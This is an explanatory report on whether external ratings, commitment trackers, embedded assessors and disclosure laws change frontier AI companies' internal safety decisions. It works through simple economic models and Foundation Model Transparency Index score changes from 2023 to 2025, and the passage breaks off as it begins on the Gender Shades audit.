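# Do outside ratings of AI companies change their internal safety decisions?

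## What outside ratings of AI companies are, and what counts as an effect

An outside rating of an AI company is a score, grade or ranking published by a body the company does not control. Since 2023, universities and nonprofits have rated companies that train large general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Governments have begun to require some of the same reporting by law. Raters generally hope that scrutiny will make the companies more careful, and the question is whether it changes what the companies decide internally.

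AI companies clearly publish more when someone scores what they publish, though they do not always keep it up. They sometimes change their written safety policies in response to ratings too. Researchers can seldom trace a decision to train or release a model to a rating.

### The documents that outsiders read

Much of the information behind these ratings comes from two kinds of company document. One is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve developers that had one by December 2025.

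Most frameworks pair a threshold with a consequence. OpenAI's has a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, which a model crosses if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Such promises, known as pause commitments, leave the developer a good deal of discretion, because it usually runs the tests, judges whether the safeguards suffice and can revise the framework later.

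A system card is the safety report that a developer issues with a particular model. It typically describes how the developer trained the model, which dangers it tested for, what the tests found and which safeguards are in place. Outside raters use these cards as evidence. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, gives Anthropic a point for disclosing how it acquires training data, citing the system card for the Claude 4 models. That card lists public web pages, third-party data, paid contractors, users who opted in and text generated at Anthropic.

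### Four forms of scrutiny

The easiest way to rate a developer is to score its public documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to usage policies. The team, from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, uses reports that the companies submit and gathers the information itself when a company submits none. The score can show that a developer has described its risk tests, but not whether it acts well on the results. A company that describes weak safeguards could therefore outscore one that has strong safeguards but doesn't describe them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade safety practices directly. Its seven experts use public evidence and a company survey, so they also depend heavily on what the companies choose to reveal.

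Other raters check whether companies kept their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. They then looked for public evidence on each indicator for sixteen companies, up to the end of 2024, and scored each indicator one or zero. The average company scored 53%, OpenAI 83% and Apple 13%. On protecting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

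That last figure is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately published, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish anything. A company may score zero because it has no protection for its model weights, or because it has protection but doesn't want to describe it to potential thieves. Some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. The tracker therefore measures publicly demonstrated follow-through, which is a lower bound on actual follow-through. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the Seoul promises, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories had failed to meet every component. Those promises included publishing a framework, so it is fairer to count a company's silence against it there.

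Assessors with inside access can examine more than companies publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and see non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies supply access and free model use. As a condition of access, each company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and could redact what it had shared. METR also acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its core assessment.

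So the assessors may know a great deal that the reader never learns. This gap persists even with embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer. Anthropic began such an arrangement with a METR team in October 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In the resulting study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

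Reporting required by law exposes much the same conduct to outsiders as ratings do, but it produces no grade, and a company cannot decline to take part. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, is the main American example. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The law also requires transparency reports, sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

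GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this state-run scheme as one in which developers, who hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain powers to check the claims. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, objects that developers still write most of the disclosures and that no rule sets a standard a model must meet before release. Both descriptions are accurate. A developer now has a legal problem if it breaks its own framework, but it can comply easily if that framework is undemanding.

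### Four levels of effect

"Did the rating work?" is too loose a question, because a company can respond at very different depths. It helps to separate four levels.

Level 1 is what the company discloses. Wan and colleagues report that in the 2024 round of the Transparency Index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and that every company also scored the year before released something new. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training.

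Level 2 is written policy, meaning the safety framework and the rules that go with it. A developer that adds a threshold for models that deceive their operators has made a change at this level. Changes can also weaken policy. In July 2026, when its index was in its fourth edition, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

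Level 3 is the staff and budget for safety work, and the authority of safety staff to stop a launch. At OpenAI, company leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. If OpenAI did so, that would be a level 3 effect. Some companies have already made a much smaller change at this level by setting up internal processes to gather and approve information for the 2024 Transparency Index, which presumably took staff time.

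Level 4 is the decision to train, release, delay or stop. Wan and colleagues note that in 2025 several developers indicated they had needed extra safeguards to reduce biological risk enough to permit release. A rating would have an effect at level 4 only if it changed a safety judgement of this kind, for instance by leading a company to spend another month testing a model it would otherwise have released.

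Effects at deeper levels are harder for outsiders to observe. Anyone can count new disclosures or compare two versions of a framework, but a transfer of authority may show up only in an unpublished organisation chart. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. If a company postpones a model without announcing it, the public may never learn that the model existed. Evidence is therefore scarcer towards level 4 partly because outsiders cannot collect it. The lack of traceable effects on release decisions is only weak evidence that ratings don't influence those decisions, and it gives no support to the claim that they do.

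### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Suppose a developer receives a D, and a year later it publishes a much better safety framework. The grade may have contributed to the improvement, but so may a new law, an accident with one of its models, a competitor's stronger framework, or a plan its staff had drafted before the grade came out.

The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Raters and regulators were also asking for similar changes. The institute advises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their danger thresholds measurable, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in a passage that METR reproduces, commits its signatories to risk tiers that "are measurable". If a signatory publishes measurable thresholds next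 year, readers won't be able to tell from the document alone whether the company was responding to the institute or to the Code.

Promises raise the same difficulty. In the White House study, the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and early signatories tended to score higher than late ones. The promise may have changed their behaviour, or companies already doing the work may have found it easy to sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report on what they did, partly to clarify whether they acted differently because of the commitment.

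Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without a rating by tracking a comparison group of similar organisations that nobody rated. In an invented example with twenty firms, a rating body publishes grades for ten, and researchers score the other ten on the same sheet without publishing the results. A year later, the rated firms have improved by 10 points on average and the unrated firms by 7. Whatever raised the unrated firms' scores, such as a new law or a scandal in the industry, presumably raised the rated firms' scores too. The effect of the rating is therefore 10 − 7 = 3 points, not the 10 points someone would get by looking only at the rated firms.

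Subtracting the unrated firms' gain isolates the effect of the rating only if the rated firms would also have gained 7 points without it. They would have gained more if the raters picked the most prominent companies, because journalists and legislators were already pressing those hardest. Researchers value randomised experiments because choosing at random which firms get a published grade removes this bias. The 3-point estimate could also be too low, since unrated firms may read the published grades and improve in case they are rated next, which would make part of their 7-point gain an effect of the rating. With only ten firms in each group, a 3-point gap could also be due to chance.

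This method is hard to apply to AI developers because there are few of them, the raters cover most of the important ones, and nobody has randomly assigned which ones get rated. Studies of other rated organisations matter here mainly because some of those studies have a comparison group.

Even when no law has changed and no accident has happened, the lowest-scoring companies tend to score higher at the next measurement whatever they do, and this rise can be mistaken for an effect of the rating. Statisticians call it regression to the mean. It happens because a score depends partly on quality and partly on luck. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave a zero whenever their search failed to turn up sufficient evidence, and they note that companies often bury important documents several layers deep on their websites. The company at the bottom of a table is probably weak and probably also unlucky.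 At the next measurement it is still weak, but on average its luck is better.

The size of the drift follows from a short formula. If the average and the spread of scores stay the same, and the relation between the two rounds is roughly a straight line, then

expected next score = average + r × (current score − average),

where r is the correlation between one round and the next: 1 if the scores are perfectly stable, 0 if they are pure luck. With an average of 50 and an r of 0.6, a firm that scored 30 can expect 50 + 0.6 × (−20) = 38. It gains 8 points without lifting a finger, and a firm that scored 70 can expect to drop to 62. To find out whether shame moved the worst performers, a researcher has to compare them with unrated firms that scored equally badly.

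Regression to the mean also has limits as an explanation. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, scored 25 on the Transparency Index in 2023, when the average was 37, and 66 in 2025, when the average was about 41. Even if scores were entirely luck, we would expect the company to rise only to about the average, which explains 12 to 16 of the 41 points it gained. But the scoring also changed. In 2023 the researchers used only public information, and from 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared these reports themselves scored considerably higher, so some of the remaining gain may reflect the work of preparing a report.

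## Why a rating might change a company's decision, in theory

A published grade can change a company's decision if someone the company depends on learns of the grade and treats the company differently because of it, and if managers expect this when they decide. It can also affect managers directly if they care about the score. Ownership influences how strong these effects are. OpenAI is still privately held, so the public cannot buy its shares. Anthropic was also privately held until 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq.

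### Who might react to a grade

A business that buys AI services could avoid a company with a poor grade. This would worry the company, private or listed, only if buyers know the grade, can switch to a comparable product and care about what was graded. The last condition is the doubtful one. A bank has good reason to care whether a model leaks its data. But if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection to the bank, so a poor grade for biological safeguards gives it little selfish reason to switch. Anthropic, which promotes its reputation for safety, receives 55% of what enterprises spend on connecting their software to language models, close to double OpenAI's share, according to Pejic (2026) in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. Pejic attributes this lead to OpenAI's choice to favour retail users over enterprises, so it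 is weak evidence that buyers reward safety.

Investors can press a company by selling its shares, voting against its directors or refusing it new money. Refusing money matters most with a private developer, which has no daily share price that a bad grade could lower. The threat to withhold money works if the company needs another funding round soon, investors think the grade matters to their returns, and the company can't find other investors who care less about the grade. OpenAI seems likely to need another round soon, since its latest quarterly operating loss was some 24 times Anthropic's by Pejic's figures, though the two companies keep their accounts differently. But investors may well want more speed and less caution. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases.

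A stock-market listing adds a share price without necessarily giving outside shareholders control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, an entity belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The commentator Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders therefore can't outvote the managers, but they can still reward or embarrass them by buying or selling shares and so moving the price. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks for safety work, and its shares closed 15.9% higher, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over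 safety concerns*. This is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because Pejic attributes the rise in the shares around that date to their inclusion in a stock index and to news that Anthropic's models might have broken some encryption standards.

A rating can affect a company through regulators, who can reach private developers as easily as listed ones. Officials have to use the rating, either as evidence or as a template for new rules, and they need the power to impose consequences the company wants to avoid. In California, where large developers must now comply with their own safety frameworks, a rater who documents a broken promise gives the authorities a lead. Under the law that Anthropic's chief executive proposes, an assessor's finding could stop a launch. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation that, by Ortutay's account, include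 mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a block on models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Governments can also punish caution. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not permit every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute and said customers might delay or forgo purchases. A safety rater might well give the company a higher score for the same restriction.

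A grade could also affect whom a developer can hire and keep. For it to affect hiring, recruits must care about safety, have other offers and believe the grade reveals something they couldn't find out for themselves, and the company must find them hard to replace. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and later resigned over safety concerns, according to The State of AI, a website relaying a Wall Street Journal interview. Coxon described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. A company that lost the kind of reputation that attracted Coxon might struggle to recruit similar people. Current employees usually know more about their company than the rater does, so a grade is useful to them mainly as a public fact they can raise in a meeting without disclosing anything confidential.

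Companies react to grades if they mind being ranked below their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. A ranking could help by making that competition visible, provided that rivals can see what earned the better grade and can copy it without falling behind on capability. Ownership matters little here, except that falling behind is riskier for a private company that is short of money. But the same companies also compete on speed. Within days of the essay, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) that, according to three sources, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Similar safety frameworks aren't necessarily a result of imitation either, since shared regulatory pressure could also produce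 them, as Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics*.

Finally, managers may simply want to deserve a good grade. For this to happen, they must respect the rater and think of themselves as careful people. It also helps if few others can overrule them, so this motive may work best at a private company controlled by its founders. But pride can also lead managers to dismiss a bad grade as the work of people who don't understand the business, and proud managers may be careful even without a rater. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei recalled that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly because it was unsure the model was safe, and that the delay had "real commercial consequences". This was just before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when nobody was yet publishing safety grades for AI companies.

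### Why ratings tip only close decisions

Suppose that a late test turns up something worrying in a finished model, and the managers consider holding it back. Let C be what the delay would cost the company, V the value that the managers themselves place on the harm avoided, and P the reputational penalty they would escape by waiting. They delay if

V + P > C.

If delaying a model's release costs a company 10 and its managers value the harm avoided at 7, they release the model. If a rating adds a reputational penalty of 4 for releasing it, waiting is worth 11 to them, and they delay. The same penalty wouldn't change their decision if the delay cost 100, because they would still release the model, or if it cost 5, because they would have waited anyway. If V is the value managers place on the harm avoided and P is the penalty, the rating changes the decision only when the delay costs between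 V and V + P, or between 7 and 11 in this example.

The relevant penalty is only the reputational damage that this particular decision would cause, multiplied by the chance that outsiders find out. If there is only a 50% chance that they learn of the rushed release, the expected penalty drops from 4 to 2, and the managers go ahead. A scorecard that averages dozens of indicators reduces the penalty further, because one release barely changes the overall score.

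The cost of waiting depends on what a company's rivals do. A delay that costs 10 when a company waits alone might cost only 5 if its competitors wait too, and the managers would then choose it even without a penalty. A rating that influenced several companies at once could therefore have a larger effect than the sum of its effects on each company alone.

Ortutay reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay "substantial", because the American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. According to Pejic's figures, Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue was growing by roughly 50% a quarter. If a six-week delay set all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue in a quarter of that size would be about 17% lower, a loss of nearly $3 billion. This rough estimate is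 probably too high, since the company would keep selling and improving its existing models. Even so, the readers of a scorecard seem unlikely to impose a loss of that order by themselves.

Anthropic delayed anyway, a month after Mowshowitz had concluded from its prospectus that it would not slow down on its own. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". In terms of the inequality, he was claiming that V was large. But the company was also under outside pressure. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that, days before the shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nobody outside the company can tell how much that pressure contributed to the delay.

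### When the measured work competes with the rest

In the account so far, a rating works like a fine for carelessness. But raters see only part of what keeps a model safe, and rewarding that part can draw effort away from the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), is the standard treatment of this multitask problem. Its opening example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test could not measure.

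A simplified version of their model fits an AI company. The company chooses how much effort m to put into safety work that raters measure, such as publishing test results, and how much effort u to put into work they don't measure, such as searching for dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. It picks the two to maximise

(b + β)m + bu − ½(m² + u²) − δmu.

Here b is the value to the company of a unit of either kind of effort without any rating, perhaps because it prevents accidents or because the managers feel a moral duty. The rating adds a reward β for measured effort only. The squared terms make each additional unit of effort cost more than the last. The number δ lies between −1 and 1. More of one kind of effort raises the cost of the other when δ is positive and lowers it when δ is negative.

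At the best choice, one more unit of each effort brings in exactly what it costs:

b + β = m + δu and b = u + δm.

Solving the two equations gives

m = b/(1 + δ) + β/(1 − δ²) and u = b/(1 + δ) − δβ/(1 − δ²).

Suppose b = 1 and true safety is 0.25m + u, so a unit of unmeasured work protects people four times as well as a unit of measured work. These invented numbers give the following results with no reward and with a reward of 0.5.

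| δ | Reward β | Measured effort m | Unmeasured effort u | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 3.00 |

When δ is 0.5, the reward doubles measured effort and halves unmeasured effort. The company's rating goes up while its models become less safe. When δ is −0.5, both efforts rise and so does safety. (Both efforts start higher in that case because each makes the other cheaper, so the fair comparison is between the two rows with the same δ.)

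In a safety team, a positive δ would mean that the people who look for hidden flaws also fill in the rater's questionnaire, and have one working week for both. A negative δ would mean that the measured work helps with the unmeasured work. For example, if a rater asks for a record of every failed safety test, the team may notice patterns in that record that reveal problems it would otherwise have missed.

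The reward changes true safety by β(0.25 − δ)/(1 − δ²), so in this example the rating reduces safety whenever δ is above 0.25. In general, it does so when δ exceeds the value of measured work relative to unmeasured work. A rating can therefore help even if the two kinds of work compete a little, as long as the rater measures things that matter. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the best reward has the same structure, and they note that the best reward for a useful task can be negative. They also prove that if an unmeasured task is essential and competes fully for a worker's attention, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer building contractors a bonus for finishing on time. The contractor would earn it by neglecting courtesy and attention to detail.

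The analogy with AI companies is imperfect because an employer designs the pay scheme and can soften it when it distorts the work. A rater decides what to measure, but the size of β depends on how customers, investors and others react to the grade. So the rater's best remedy is to choose indicators that help the unmeasured work, or to measure more of that work.

Companies have remedies too. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A developer could have a separate reporting team deal with raters, so that researchers don't have to. This helps less if both teams draw on one fixed safety budget, because they then compete for money. A larger budget eases that competition. Nolan reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into alignment (making models act as people intend), security,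 monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

### Changing the display instead of the work

The company may, however, reallocate nothing that matters. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation that conforms to these expectations, which Meyer and Rowan called myths, gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive. But structures that satisfy outsiders may get in the way of the work, so the organisation loosens the connection between the two, which is known as decoupling. It keeps the official structure on display, relaxes internal control, and lets its staff carry on much as before.

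An AI developer that decoupled its published policies from its decisions would publish a fuller safety framework and set up a review board, but the people who decide on launches would weigh the same things as they had the year before. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who cheated by giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. The developer would not need to cheat or lie, because its framework could be accurate in every sentence and still be worded too loosely to forbid any launch that anyone wants.

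The theory could also explain why safety frameworks look alike. As Boxenbaum recounts in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Meyer and Rowan expected myths to become more entrenched as more organisations conform to them, until the organisations resemble one another. Most safety frameworks include conditions for halting deployment. If the theory is right, this similarity is good evidence of what outsiders expect a framework to contain, but weak evidence of what any company would do when a halt became expensive.

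Decoupling is easiest when outsiders read a company's documents but never see its work, which is how most raters of AI companies operate. It is harder to sustain when an assessor is on site. People inside the company can also undermine it, since some members of a review board created for show may insist on doing real reviews.

### Four predictions

If ratings tip close decisions, new disclosures should appear soon after a rating, revised policies later, and changes in authority or release dates last and least often. Adding a paragraph to a safety report takes little work, so even a small penalty for a poor rating is enough to justify it, whereas holding back a model is a large sacrifice. Decoupling, in which a company changes its stated policies but not its practices, would produce the same early pattern, so the two explanations can be told apart only by whether the harder changes ever follow.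 The close-decision argument would be seriously weakened if companies delayed models in response to a grade before improving their documentation.

Low-rated companies should change their safety decisions the most in response to ratings. They have the most to be embarrassed about, and they usually have easy improvements left to make, while companies near the top have already made them. The prediction could fail if companies are rated low because neither they nor their customers care about safety. A fair test also has to allow for regression to the mean, because unusually low scores tend to rise at the next rating even when a company has changed nothing.

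The consequences attached to a score should matter more than the score itself. If a government agency bought only from companies above a certain grade, the penalty P would include a lost contract and would change more decisions. Researchers could test this by comparing how companies respond to the same kind of score with and without such consequences. But a bigger response isn't always a safer one. In the multitask model with δ at 0.5, raising the reward from 0.5 to 1 reduces unmeasured effort to zero. High stakes also give companies a reason to pressure the rater, especially when they pay for the rating.

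Measured practices should improve more than unmeasured ones. In the model this holds for every value of δ, because a reward of β raises measured effort by β/(1 − δ²) and changes unmeasured effort, up or down, by only δ times as much. Larger improvements in the scored items would therefore not show whether a rating had helped. To find out, researchers need to observe a safety practice that the rater did not score. If that practice got worse, the rating drew effort away from it. If it improved, the measured work helped the rest. If it stayed the same while the score rose, decoupling is the more likely explanation.

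## Transparency scores and repeat audits of AI companies

The prediction that disclosure will respond first to outside ratings is the easiest to check, because researchers have scored disclosure three times. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) covered ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Its stated aim was to encourage developers to share more information. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024, and fell to about 41 in 2025.

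### How the researchers score a company

Each of the index's 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the first two editions, 32 of them were about the resources that go into a model (data, labour, computing power), 33 were about the model itself, and 35 were about its distribution and use. One indicator was whether the developer discloses what it pays the people who produce its training data.

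The first edition used only public information. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreeing about 85% of the time and settling the rest by discussion. Companies then had two weeks to contest their scores. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same indicators, but with information supplied by the companies. The researchers wrote to the leadership of 19 companies, and 14 submitted reports. The researchers scored the reports, sent them back, and discussed them with the companies for several weeks by email and video call. During those weeks, a company could still gain a point by publishing new information.

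Companies can change their scores considerably by contesting them. Wan and colleagues report that in 2025, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators after seeing their initial scores. This raised the average score by 9.7 points, to about 41, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it is willing to put into the index.

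### Why the average rose in 2024

Most of the 21-point rise came from information that companies had not published before, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44. The list of companies had also changed, and five of the eight returning developers entered a different model, which may explain some of the other seven points. Some companies may also have pointed to documents that the researchers had missed in 2023.

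Some of the new facts were substantial. Writer, an American startup, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, emitting the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. OpenAI gained only one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had taken down a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

Many of the points took little effort to earn, as one would expect if ratings change only close decisions. Companies disclosed the most new information about labour practices, largely because several stated that they used no outside data workers. Twelve of the 14 developers described their models' risks, but only five earned the point for evaluating unintentional harms, such as bias, and only four earned the point for evaluating deliberate misuse. Companies that withheld information sometimes cited legal exposure or trade secrets. Others didn't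 have the information, or found it hard to get lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree on releasing it. The internal reporting processes that some companies built for the 2024 index should have made this agreement easier to reach.

It is less clear that the 2023 grades caused the improvement. All eight returning developers raised their scores, by an average of 19 points. But the six newcomers, which had no earlier grade, averaged 57.5, about a point less than the returning companies. If embarrassment over the first grade had been the main cause, the gap between the two groups should have been wider. The comparison is loose, because the newcomers had chosen to take part and could read the 2023 results. Three of the six had also openly released their model weights, compared with three of the eight returning companies, and such developers tend to score higher. Still, the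 comparison suggests that directly requesting 100 specific answers raised scores more than the earlier grade did. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about transparency, which is anecdotal evidence that customer pressure can lead companies to disclose more.

### Why it fell in 2025

Individual companies changed less than the 17-point fall in 2025 suggests. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only six points, from 55 to 49. Much of the rest came from changes in which companies were scored. The five developers that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

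| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
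| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

The indicators had changed too. Nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. Wan and colleagues made some stricter. For example, a developer could no longer earn a point with a description as vague as "text generation" and had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. They made others easier, for instance by asking only for the five largest sources of each kind of data. Without rescoring the old disclosures on the new indicators, nobody can tell from the totals how much less a company was disclosing.

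Comparing a company's answers on the same point in both years gives better evidence. Meta's decline is largely real by this test. In 2024 it disclosed that it had trained Llama 2 on 16,000 Nvidia chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number. It also stopped describing which kinds of behaviour the model should avoid. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Meta wrote its own submission in both years, so the researchers can't simply have overlooked the information.

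OpenAI also stopped sharing some information. It named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. In the system card for GPT-4, it explained how reviewers and automated systems detect misuse and how penalties escalate from a warning to a ban. The card for its later model o3 had much less on enforcement. AI21 Labs, despite its high score, stopped disclosing the size of its training data, its computing power and its energy use.

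Mistral's score fell the most, but its drop is harder to interpret. The index assessed a Mistral model with freely available weights in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, when the company earned no points for the resources behind the model. Mistral also submitted no report in 2025, so the index team compiled one from public sources. Reports compiled this way averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for those that companies wrote themselves. The gap exists partly because the team can't include facts that a company has never published, and partly because secretive companies are less likely to submit a report. The team also compiled Anthropic's 2025 report, although Anthropic commented on the draft. Anthropic's score dropped by only five points, which the changes in method could fully explain.

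In most of these cases the company had released a new model and disclosed less about it than about the old one. Raters therefore have to obtain the same disclosures again for each new model, and companies were cooperating less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. The previous year's reporting processes had evidently not made participation routine across the industry.

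Developers may now be sharing privately some information that they used to publish. According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), developers increasingly share information privately, and recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. The index doesn't count private disclosure, so a developer's score could fall even while a regulator learns more.

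### Avoiding the bottom of the table

Wan and colleagues noticed that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in their sample (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored between 31 and 46. They suggest that these large companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but see little reward for a high one. If so, secrecy harms a company's reputation much less once the company is out of the lowest-scoring group.

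The earlier scores fit this reading. The same five companies scored between 12 and 54 in 2023, between 41 and 60 in 2024, and between 31 and 46 in 2025. Amazon rose from the bottom of the group, while Meta and OpenAI fell from the top. But regression to the mean would also bring the scores closer together, so the convergence supports this reading only modestly.

xAI fits the reading badly. It scored 14, level with Midjourney for last place, and submitted no report. Wan and colleagues class it among the established technology firms because it includes the social network X, so it isn't a small startup that nobody watches. At least one prominent developer was willing to finish last.

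IBM's 95 suggests that a company can also benefit from a high score. IBM is the only company in the sample that gives outsiders access to its training data, and it advertises its models to businesses as offering "enterprise-grade trust". The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses. The four companies that do so averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask what went into it. Business customers may therefore reward openness, but Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored 39.

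The large developers might also have scored in the middle of the ranking without paying attention to it. Forum members scored worse than the other companies on the resources behind their models, where copyright lawsuits and competition make disclosure risky, but slightly better on distribution and use, where many of the points are for written policies that a large company has the staff to produce. The scores can't show which explanation is right, and Wan and colleagues offer theirs only as a hypothesis.

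The total score is a rough guide for readers interested in safety. Only ten of the 100 indicators are in the sections on a model's risks and the protections built into it, though several others touch on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM each earned four of the five points for protections, but IBM's total was more than twice as high as either of the other two.

One of those protections is security against the theft of model weights, on which 11 of the 16 companies in the White House study had scored zero. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The two studies used different samples and standards, but the disclosures make it more plausible that some of the companies that scored zero had security measures they hadn't disclosed. Even Anthropic and Google, which had withheld other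 information for security reasons, disclosed enough to earn the point.

### The Gender Shades audit and its repeat

The only study of AI companies with a comparison group is older, and it measured how well a product worked. Gender Shades, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, audited software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii in May 2017, using pictures of members of parliament from six countries. The pictures showed roughly similar numbers of women and men, and of people with darker and lighter skin. All three products made very few mistakes on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women.

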